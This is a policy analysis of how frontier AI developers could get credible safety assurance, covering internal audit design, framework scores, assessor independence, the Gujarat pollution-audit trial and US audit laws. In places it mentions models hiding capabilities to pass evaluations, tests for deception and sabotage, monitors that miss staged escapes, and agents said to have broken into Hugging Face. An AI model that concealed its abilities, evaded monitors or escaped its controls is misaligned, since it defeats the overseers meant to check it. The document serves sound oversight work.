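In a 2023 paper, Schuett focused on the third line alone and argued that frontier developers in particular need it. He noted that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, sometimes until long after release, and that the methods for assessing them are new. Every developer will therefore have some flawed risk practices, and some of the flaws will probably stay hidden unless someone is assigned to look for them. As far as he could tell from public information, no frontier developer had assigned anyone to do so.

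Schuett describes how model evaluations, the tests that developers use to decide whether a model is dangerous, can mislead. A developer may never test for a particular capability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and learn from industry bodies which tests other developers run. Laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show decision-makers how far they can rely on the tests. The evaluators are also often the people who built the model, and they have reason to play down a worrying result. Auditors could oversee the discussion of results and challenge convenient interpretations.

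The last problem is that most evaluations record only a model's behaviour, so a model able to hide its abilities could pass. Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves. He compares this to the work of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose mandate is to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail. That team looks more like a verification team than internal audit. Auditors who build the company's deception tests could not later judge them independently, so it would be better for a stress-testing team to run the tests and for auditors to examine them.

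Schuett also proposes that internal audit check whether the company follows its safety framework. When he wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. Pausing is extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They may follow the framework only on paper. Auditors could check for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

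The board would benefit too, because it increasingly takes part in such decisions. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI in November 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them then had to resign. The directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett treats those reports with caution and concedes that nobody can tell what internal audit would have changed. Still, the episode shows how much can go wrong when directors and executives don't have the same information. Internal audit could also receive concerns from employees who fear retaliation (see the section on written findings).

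#### His caveats

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. He thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessment methods, and that repeating the work could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can benefit the developer as well as society, and cites the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price, a loss of about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were punishing visible errors in a product, so the example gives no reason to think they would punish a developer for poor tests of a dangerous capability if nobody outside the company had noticed.

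Senior managers can also capture internal audit. The auditors may be formally independent, but executives often find informal ways to influence them, and Schuett cites several studies that describe independence as a continuing struggle. He therefore wants external assessors as well.

Schuett also worries that few candidates know both auditing and frontier AI, and that nobody has yet written an audit method for frontier developers. Such a method might soon be out of date. He suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. He adds that developers racing to release models may press auditors to rush, and that no law at the time obliged managers to support the auditors.

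More assurance can also make a board worse informed. Directors who receive separate reports from risk managers, auditors and outside assessors may suffer what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue", and gaps between the reports may go unnoticed. He wants everyone who gives assurance to use the same terms and thresholds, and to submit integrated reports where appropriate. An integrated report would save directors time, but it would also let whoever compiles it soften an outsider's finding, so the board committee should get the original reports too.

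Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these limits, and that regulation may eventually have to require internal audit because developers should not "grade their own homework". But all his evidence comes from other industries.

### Four choices in designing the function

Schuett left open how a developer would set up internal audit and what its staff would do day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact in London, address both questions in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They draw on professional standards and examples from other industries rather than a trial at a developer. A company has to decide what to audit, who should do it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

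#### What to audit

Auditors usually start from a list of the company's most serious risks. They trace how each could come about, and the controls that apply at each step become candidates for an audit. If the risk is that an outsider uses the company's model for a catastrophic cyberattack, the candidates include the tests of the model's hacking ability, the software that blocks harmful answers, monitoring after release, incident response and the decision to release the model. The chief audit executive proposes an audit plan and the board approves it.

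Gomez and colleagues sort the candidates into three levels. Audits of the model itself, such as checks on whether the tests of dangerous capabilities are valid, come closest to the source of the risk. They also cost the most, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as logging, access controls and incident response, can borrow from established cybersecurity practice and stay valid longer. They can show whether staff would notice a model misbehaving, but not how often the model misbehaves.

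Governance audits examine who makes decisions, what information they have, and whether the company follows its safety framework. They are the cheapest and least disruptive kind of audit, but they can miss what is happening in the technical systems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax. The credit reporting company had risk registers and incident policies, but staff left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in a large data breach in 2017.

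The most resilient programme covers all three levels, but it also has the highest total cost. A company that cannot afford it all at once could use its own past incidents to decide where to start. An audit of model evaluations alone would have missed the problems in OpenAI's systems and decisions in June and July.

#### Who does the work

In-house auditors know the company's systems and can examine secrets on site. But outsiders may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially, and an auditor who recently worked on a safety team may have to audit a control they helped design. Gomez and colleagues propose a cooling-off period to prevent this. An outside firm brings experience, looks more independent and can start sooner. But it knows less about how the company works, sensitive material has to leave the premises, and the firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting to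 the company.

They favour co-sourcing, in which the company employs its own chief audit executive, who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive evidence can stay with the employees. They cite as an example METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence. This approach protects secrets, but it leaves the outside reviewer judging the company's answers.

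A company can change who does its internal audit as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outside firms, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Co-sourcing creates a risk for the accord's signatories. A firm that helps the chief audit executive is working as part of the company's internal audit. If the same firm is also the external assessor, it may have to assess its own work, and the company will have one check where it appears to have two.

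#### How often

Internal audit has two schedules, one for revising the audit plan and one for auditing each area. Professional standards require a new risk assessment for the plan at least once a year. Gomez and colleagues think a frontier developer should also update its plan during the year, for example every quarter. These updates take few resources, mainly the chief audit executive's time.

Audits take a lot of work. In Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan, auditing the tests of hacking ability takes 100 days of work, the software that blocks harmful answers another 100, and incident response 80. High-risk areas in other industries typically get an audit every year, but findings about an AI company can become outdated sooner. Gomez and colleagues note that the computing power used to train notable models has doubled about every six months. They recommend yearly audits as a baseline,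 with more frequent ones after serious incidents or for the highest risks. Continuous automated checks can supplement these audits, but someone has to check that the automation works.

One proposal for emerging problems is a rapid review, which gives limited assurance within six to eight weeks. At OpenAI, an internal team observed the agents' notes around 26 May. A rapid review that began that day would have ended between 7 and 21 July, so it might not have finished before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Internal audit could have helped by examining the response rules before May, but it is too slow to replace someone with the authority to stop a run.

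#### What auditors may see

Internal auditors expect unrestricted access, which is harder to grant at a company whose models could be dangerous if stolen. Gomez and colleagues divide the evidence into four types, building on earlier work on outside reviews of safety frameworks.

- *Structural* information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern safety. It is the least sensitive, and they see little reason to restrict it.
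- *Procedural* information describes how policies should work in detail. A leak could help an attacker get around the controls.
- *Operational* information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff really do. Without it, auditors can judge only whether a control looks sensible on paper.
- *Technical* information includes logs, evaluation results and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It is the most dangerous to leak, but audits of models and systems depend on it.

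In the 27 June case, an auditor could have read in the policies what the on-call staff should have done, but would have had to check the incident records and ask the staff to find out why they did something else.

Companies can give auditors partial access instead of granting or refusing it in full. They can give each auditor only what a task requires, use secure rooms from which nobody can export data, or limit how long auditors may look and how much they may see. OpenAI similarly allowed Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to inspect the hidden reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate.

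When a company still refuses to provide evidence, auditors should give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. The alternative, "reasonable assurance", requires enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. A board committee that receives a limited assurance report about a dangerous model should ask who withheld the evidence and why.

Gomez and colleagues rated cost, friction and risk using informed judgement, since they had no developer's experience to measure. The case for an in-house chief audit executive is still strong, because someone has to connect the audits from one year to the next and report the results to the board, and a succession of outside firms would find that difficult.

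### Commitment 8 of the European code

Besides reporting deadlines, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes an assurance duty. Its eighth commitment covers responsibility for systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. According to Gomez and colleagues, each signatory must define, allocate and document who is responsible for assessing whether its processes for identifying, reducing and monitoring those risks are adequate. The results must go to the management body or an equivalent governance body, such as the board.

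The accord names an internal team and an external assessor, while the code emphasizes assurance to the board and lets the company decide who provides it. The company could use an internal audit department, an outside firm or a mixture, and Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper partly to guide that choice.

A company bound by both could run a verification team for the accord and have internal audit assess that team's work for the code. It might be tempted to use one team for both, but then the people who advised on the controls would also be assuring the board about them. Gomez and colleagues' account suggests that the code leaves companies considerable freedom over structure, so the protection depends on how each company uses that freedom.

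### Safety roles inside the developers

Several developers already have people or committees that review safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes what twelve companies had published about these roles. None of the roles at the three best-known developers is an internal audit role.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends next steps to the company's leadership. The leaders make the final decision, and they may accept the remaining risk or decide without the group. A board committee can review their decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. However, under the framework, the committee gets those reports from the leadership, and the quoted provisions give the group no direct way to report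 to the directors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had more power under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in May 2025. The officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and oversaw how the company carried out the policy, including whether it had enough resources. Staff sent reports on capabilities and safeguards to the officer and the chief executive, who made the final decision together. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

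The officer therefore reached the board, but as one of the two people responsible for the decision. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the first or second line. Either way, someone who approves a release cannot give the board independent assurance about it.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three review bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced the names with an "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still do the work, but an outsider can no longer tell from the framework who reviews a decision, let alone who can overrule the reviewers.

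None of these provisions gives the board the right to appoint or dismiss the people in these roles, as it can with a head of internal audit, so an inconvenient adviser may be easy to replace.

Among the signatories, Nvidia's framework comes closest to describing the accord's verification team. It mentions risk management teams with the authority and expertise to intervene but does not define their roles. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50%, the highest score for a central risk function. No company had a team that coordinated all its AI risk management.

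### How the frameworks score on internal audit

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from a risk management scheme that team member Siméon Campos developed with others. The scheme adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others checked them for consistency between companies. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", scored lower than firm ones.

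Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Internal audit was one of the weakest areas.

| Score for internal audit | Companies | Commitment in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Microsoft | The framework falls under the company's governance procedures, including independent internal audit |
| 25% | Anthropic | Some independent validation and internal compliance reviews, but no named audit function |
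| 25% | G42 | Independent internal audits of compliance with the policy |
| 10% | Google DeepMind | Governance reviews by an unspecified body |
| 10% | xAI | Regular reviews of its own compliance, without independent audit |
| 0% | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | None |

Even Microsoft's score is uncertain, because its framework does not make clear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. Microsoft did not sign the accord. Of the companies that did, Anthropic scored highest, at 25%, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero. OpenAI scored 90% for its board's oversight of risk, so on paper its directors were ready to receive independent assurance but had no internal auditors to provide it.

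A company that scored zero may still have auditors, because Stelling and colleagues scored only the published frameworks and left out other documents and internal practice. Gomez and colleagues note that internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Amazon, Meta and Nvidia probably have audit departments. Their zeros mean that their published frameworks do not commit those departments to auditing frontier safety. A framework can also overstate what a company does. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without the document describing the model's evaluations.

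The scores also reflect judgement, and the difference between 10% and 25% matters less than whether there is a named function at all. The researchers published their reasons and quotations so that readers can disagree. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's result.

They estimate that a company that copied its peers' best governance commitments would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. They suggest the gap may come from companies not adopting practices that already exist. That may be true of risk committees and external audits, but the best framework scored only 50% on internal audit, so a developer would have to look outside the industry for a complete model.

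xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and the scores reflect the newer versions. In several places, both companies had replaced firm commitments with discretionary ones without clearly explaining why. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, too late for scoring, so its 25% score and the account of its Responsible Scaling Officer are based on version 2.2. For OpenAI, the study quotes the Preparedness Framework, not the Frontier Governance Framework cited later, which contained the company's incident plan.

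In version 3, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published its reasons. This weakens one of Schuett's arguments for internal audit, that auditors could check whether a company honours its promise to pause. If a company has withdrawn the promise, auditors who test only compliance will find no breach. They would need a mandate from the board to judge whether the remaining safeguards are adequate.

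## What makes an assessor independent

Layered assurance depends on one check catching what another misses. Suppose the engineers who run a developer's controls, the internal verification team and the external assessor each miss 20% of the faults in those controls. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that a shared cause makes all three groups miss the same 5% of faults. If each group still misses 20% overall, it must miss about 15.8% of the remaining faults (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.20). The chance that all three miss a fault is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³, or about 5.4%. That is 54 faults in every thousand, nearly seven times the 8 expected if the groups missed faults independently.

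With these illustrative figures, adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would lower the 5.4% only to 5.1%, while keeping three checks and halving the blind spot would lower it to 3.1%. A developer that already has several checks therefore gains more by making them less alike than by adding another.

Shared tests are the most obvious reason that several layers of AI assurance could fail together. If all three groups stage escape attempts from the same list, they will all miss any route that isn't on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between outside work that confirms the developer's assessments and outside work that applies the assessor's own methods. Repeating a developer's test can expose mistakes in how staff ran or scored it, but not gaps in the test itself.

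Withheld data has the same effect. A second reviewer of the Hugging Face attack who was given the same files as Wijk and colleagues would also have seen almost nothing from before 6 July.

Assessors may also come from the same small circle as the people they assess. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff. Members of the two groups often know one another and think alike about which AI risks matter, which could produce an intellectual "monoculture". An assessor from this pool might face no pressure from the developer and still overlook the same things that the developer does.

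### Threats to independence

#### Who pays and who chooses

Suppose two firms bid to assess the monitor in the earlier example. One wants a month to devise new escape attempts, while the other offers to repeat the developer's own tests in a week. The developer has a release date to meet, so it picks the second firm. Without anyone lying, both firms have learned that faster, less demanding assessments win contracts.

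Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and if one agency refused a top rating, the bank could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings.

The simplest safeguard is a fee that does not depend on the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider this necessary but insufficient, because an assessor may still believe that future work depends on pleasing the client. They also want no single client to provide a material share of an audit firm's revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Those limits would be hard to apply here because an assessor that worked only for the accord's six signatories and earned the same from each would get about 17%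 of its fees from each client. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or firms with other lines of business.

A stronger safeguard is to stop developers from choosing their own assessors. In the scheme that Kalkar and colleagues propose, an oversight body would decide which assessors qualify, and a separately governed fund would collect fees from developers, assign the assessors and pay them. Neither developers nor assessors would help govern the fund. In some cases, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority already appoints a "skilled person" to review a firm, and the firm pays. Most of a developer's leverage comes from choosing the assessor, so a scheme like this could work even if each developer paid for its own assessment.

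Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start a common fund with its members' money. This might raise money quickly, but Kalkar and colleagues' conditions would require the members to give up control of the fund.

Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence on which works best. They see promise in payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. They also want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, when the signatories are due to have hired their own auditors.

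Gomez and colleagues see a conflict of interest in internal audit firms that also sell consulting, and external assessors face the same conflict. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside firms that design tests for a developer or add capacity in busy periods, but a firm that has done this work can't easily judge those tests impartially. Kalkar and colleagues would bar assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

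#### Shares, job moves and long relationships

Many of the people best able to examine a frontier model used to work for a developer and still own shares in it. Someone who leaves a developer to join an assessor might lose money by delaying the developer's next release. Many frontier developers are private companies, so former employees often cannot sell their shares quickly.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and have other team members disclose theirs. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule that excludes from the assessment anyone who holds shares in the company or whose immediate family does.

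An assessor who has just left the company or hopes to work there can also be biased. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, which Gomez and colleagues propose for internal auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, if a long period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. They also want the lead auditor to sign the findings, partly because a subcontractor could otherwise do all the work while someone else led the audit in name only.

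Assessors can also grow too close to a client even if they own no shares in it and don't want a job there. This matters most in embedded assessments, where they work beside the developer's staff for weeks. Rotating assessors between engagements can reduce the risk, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests. However, each new assessor then has to learn the company's systems.

#### Who sets the scope

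A developer can get a favourable report from an honest assessor by choosing what the assessor examines. It might ask for tests of a public chatbot when the larger risk lies in agents that run only inside the company. According to Brundage and colleagues, third-party assessments in early 2026 still concentrated on public products, especially the models themselves, and assessors seldom saw internal deployments, governance or safety culture. Wijk and colleagues did examine internal agents, but their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation.

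An assessor needs the right to choose its methods and to widen the inquiry when it finds something unexpected. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor record its questions, measures and criteria for success before it sees any results. Otherwise, either side could redefine success afterwards.

If assessors had complete freedom, one with strong views about AI could decide which risks count. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which systems need outside verification and that a standards body set minimum requirements for the tests. Every finding would state the version and conditions it covers and what the assessor did not examine.

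#### Dependence on the developer for access

Outsiders need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, its training records or the logs of internal agents. Assessors may feel pressure to soften a finding because future access depends on good relations with the developer, even when they receive no payment. METR, for example, takes no money for its risk assessments but uses access and computing credits that developers provide.

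Outside researchers who work without the developer's cooperation have less protection. They may lose access or face legal threats for probing a model, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Some scholars have therefore called for a legal safe harbour for evaluators who act in good faith.

Time is also a form of access. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have demanded very short turnaround times and limited what evaluators could learn about a model. An assessor with three days will probably run existing tests, which brings back the problem of shared tests.

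Contracts can settle an assessor's access before anyone knows what the assessor will find, and can include a procedure for requesting more, but the parties cannot foresee every request. If a developer refuses evidence without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may, so that the refusal counts against the developer's claim instead of only narrowing what the report covers.

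Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how far a conclusion relies on the company's word. The first describes the best current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company at the fourth, but neither the third nor the fourth is yet feasible. Labelling a report with its level would at least show directors how much the assessor had to take on trust.

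#### Who controls publication

Suppose an assessor finds that a monitor misses a third of staged escapes. The developer has a legitimate reason to keep the successful escape routes secret, but it may also want to hide the failure rate. If the same people decide whether to publish each, they can cite security as a reason to withhold the rate too.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, lets developers read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information. Developers may not remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. This seems workable, because developers can protect their secrets without controlling the conclusions.

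Developers need a chance to correct errors. Brundage and colleagues would allow this at fixed points in the audit and record each objection so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with it. Control of the evidence matters as much as control of the text, because an assessor whose notes stay with the developer may be free to publish but unable to support its findings.

### What an internal team can meet

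An internal team can get access more easily than an outsider can. If the board approves an internal audit team's plan, the team's scope can be protected too, but the accord's verification team has no such protection.

A company controls the jobs and pay of all its internal teams, so its internal auditors' careers depend on it even if they receive no shares or bonuses tied to releases. They can report freely to the directors, but they normally have no right to inform the public.

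For these reasons Brundage and colleagues regard internal audit on its own as "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance". That is a fair judgement about assurance to the public, but a company should still have internal audit. An internal auditor can tell the outside assessor which logs to request, and the assessor can publish findings that the auditor cannot. For this to work, the two need to be able to talk without going through management.

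### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its environmental auditor. The researchers ran it for two years with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to get a yearly audit from a firm they hired and paid. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample,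 would have cost about 40,000. The researchers inferred that some auditors were not taking pollution readings.

The sample covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
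- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the accuracy of auditors' reports in both groups.

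Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the pollution standard. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when the same auditors were compared across the two systems, so better auditors do not explain it.

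Plants also polluted less under the reform. When the researchers measured pollution at the plants about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants that greatly exceeded the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. The reform did not lead more plants to submit audits, and about three in ten submitted none in a given year. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

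#### What carries over to AI

The signatories' auditors will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because they too will know who would hire them next. In Gujarat, certification and limits on repeat engagements had not prevented false reports, so similar rules may not be enough for AI. Honest people may also respond to incentives without noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

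The measurements are harder to apply to AI. The colleges and the auditors measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and standard procedures, but two assessors of an AI model may get different results because they worded their prompts differently. Paying for agreement could therefore punish a good assessor or reward one who copies the usual tests. Replication is easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can freeze a version of a model for a second assessor, whereas a plant's pollution changes from day to day. It is still often difficult, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, because the second assessor needs a near-identical version and a full record of the original procedure.

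Randomly assigning assessors would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and they did much the same job. AI assessors are fewer and more specialised, so a specialist in deceptive models could not sensibly replace one in biological weapons. An oversight body could instead choose findings at random for a second specialist to replicate.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off. Without that threat, more honest reports might not have led the plants to change anything. The accord gives nobody comparable power, so better assessments alone might not produce the change in behavior seen in Gujarat.

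Where no agreed measure exists, a planted fault might test an assessor better than a repeat reading. Forensic laboratories test their staff with disguised samples, and Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI evaluators. With the board committee's approval, somebody could switch off part of a monitor in a test environment and see whether the assessor reports it. This would test both competence and candour, though a developer that knew about the fault could steer the assessor towards it.

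### Rules for financial auditors after Enron

The United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. The act put the auditors of public companies under a new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, investigates them and can fine them. Companies and broker-dealers must pay fees to fund the board.

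The act also stopped auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because those services could earn the auditor more than the audit and make it reluctant to upset the client. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added rules that restrict such work and require its disclosure. The act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditor, and required the lead audit partner to change every five years.

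Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any sector that had fundamentally changed the incentives this creates.

The post-Enron rules therefore rely on supervising the auditor, but AI assessors have no such supervisor yet. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body re-examine a random sample of assessments, along with high-consequence cases and those that draw credible complaints. An assessor whose conclusions were unsupported would have to repeat the work at its own expense, and it would lose new assignments after serious or repeated failures.

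The accord's signatories could adopt one of the American rules without waiting for a law and let the board committee hire the external assessor. Management would lose the power to replace an assessor whose findings it disliked. The committee's members would need to be independent of management.

### Current requirements for AI assessors

Eight evaluation organisations, including METR and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard covers access, conflicts of interest, freedom to choose methods, transparent reporting and sensitive information. Under the standard, evaluators' pay must not depend on results, and they must disclose any financial dependence on a client. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, applies it in its own publication policy. AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it, so a developer can hire an evaluator that has not adopted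 it.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues goes further on money and staff. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so some could gain from a larger market for audits. They still recommend limits that would constrain their employers.

Illinois enacted the first audit requirement for frontier AI developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The act covers developers that train models above a set amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares SB 315 with the main alternatives.

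| Text | Force | What it requires on independence | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 standard | Voluntary, for evaluators | No pay tied to results; disclosure of conflicts; evaluator controls its methods | Usually the developer |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, January 2026 | Proposal | No direct shares for lead auditors; no material dependence on one client; separation from consulting; cooling-off periods | The company for now, with research into alternatives |
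| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with annual audits from 2028 | No financial interest between developer and auditor; no pay tied to results; disclosure of conflicts | The developer |
| California SB 813 | State designation of assessors, with no duty on developers to use them | Applicants must demonstrate independence | The developer, if it wants an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 | Registration alone does not establish independence | The law does not assign auditors |
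| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | External evaluators must be independent, where signatories can find qualified ones | The developer |

The Illinois act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". A developer also "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". The auditor must have relevant expertise and receive all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The report must list the people involved and their conflicts, and the lead auditor must sign it.

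The act's ban on financial interests seems to apply to the audit firm, while individual staff need only disclose conflicts, so an employee who owns shares in the developer might be able to work on the audit. The audit clause also has no cooling-off period, cap on revenue from one client or express ban on consulting. The act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which may fill some of these gaps.

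Illinois developers may restrict the auditor's notes and require work on their premises. They then publish the report with redactions within 30 days and send that version to the state. Permitted grounds for redaction include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The developer must keep an unredacted copy, but outsiders would normally be unable to check whether a redaction protects a real secret or just hides something embarrassing.

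California passed SB 813 in September 2026. Under it, an organisation can earn the state's designation as an independent verification organisation, meaning a recognised expert body that assesses AI systems. It has to demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods for [AI] evaluation", as quoted by Kalkar and colleagues. The companion measure, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Unlike Illinois, which will have compulsory audits but no list of assessors, California will have a list but will not require developers to commission an assessment.

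The European code's wording on independence has a similar weakness. The code requires independent external assessors under specified conditions, but risk management standards give little practical guidance on how to secure their independence, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Developers that sign the code and comply with it are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act, which gives them a reason to accept the requirement. Meta, which signed the accord, had not signed the code by January 2026.

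None of the six texts yet takes the choice of assessor away from the developer. Connecticut has begun a pilot in which the state selects up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against its own standards, which is closer to the Gujarat model. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require federally licensed organisations to assess large developers every six months. Licensing would exclude the least suitable assessors, but developers could still choose whichever of the rest suited them.

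### The shortage of assessors

Strict independence rules may leave too few competent people to do the work. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety assessment of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government-backed institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Barring everyone who holds shares in a developer, recently worked for one or has a large contract with one could exclude many of the people who know how to test models for deception. The Frontier Model Forum also says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but independent researchers agree about the shortage.

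A company could then satisfy the rules by hiring an accounting firm that has no ties to AI developers but knows little about which tests matter. The firm's report might reassure the directors more than it should.

The arithmetic at the start of this section gives a rough sense of the trade-off between skill and independence. Suppose the two internal groups share a blind spot that the outside assessor does not have, and the assessor's errors are unrelated to theirs. The assessor could then miss 70% of the faults, and the three checks together would miss 5.2%, slightly less than the 5.4% they would miss with a skilled assessor who shares the blind spot. But unskilled assessors tend to miss the subtle faults that other people also miss, so their errors would not really be unrelated. Independence can make up for some lack of skill, but probably much less than this calculation suggests.

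Many safeguards do not reduce the number of assessors. A fund can assign and pay the people whom developers now hire. A contract can separate pay from results, let the assessor widen the scope and prevent the developer from deleting unfavourable findings. Developers lose some control under these rules, but the shortage of assessors is a poor argument against them. It is a better argument against long cooling-off periods, low limits on revenue from one client and blanket bans on shareholders, which can reduce that number.

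Brundage and colleagues suggest narrower exceptions to those rules. A specialist with a conflict of interest could answer a limited technical question under a lead auditor who has none, and several small organisations could form a consortium. They want auditors to justify and prominently disclose each departure from normal practice. Kalkar and colleagues suggest training, certification and proficiency tests, which could enlarge the pool of assessors and bring in people from other fields.

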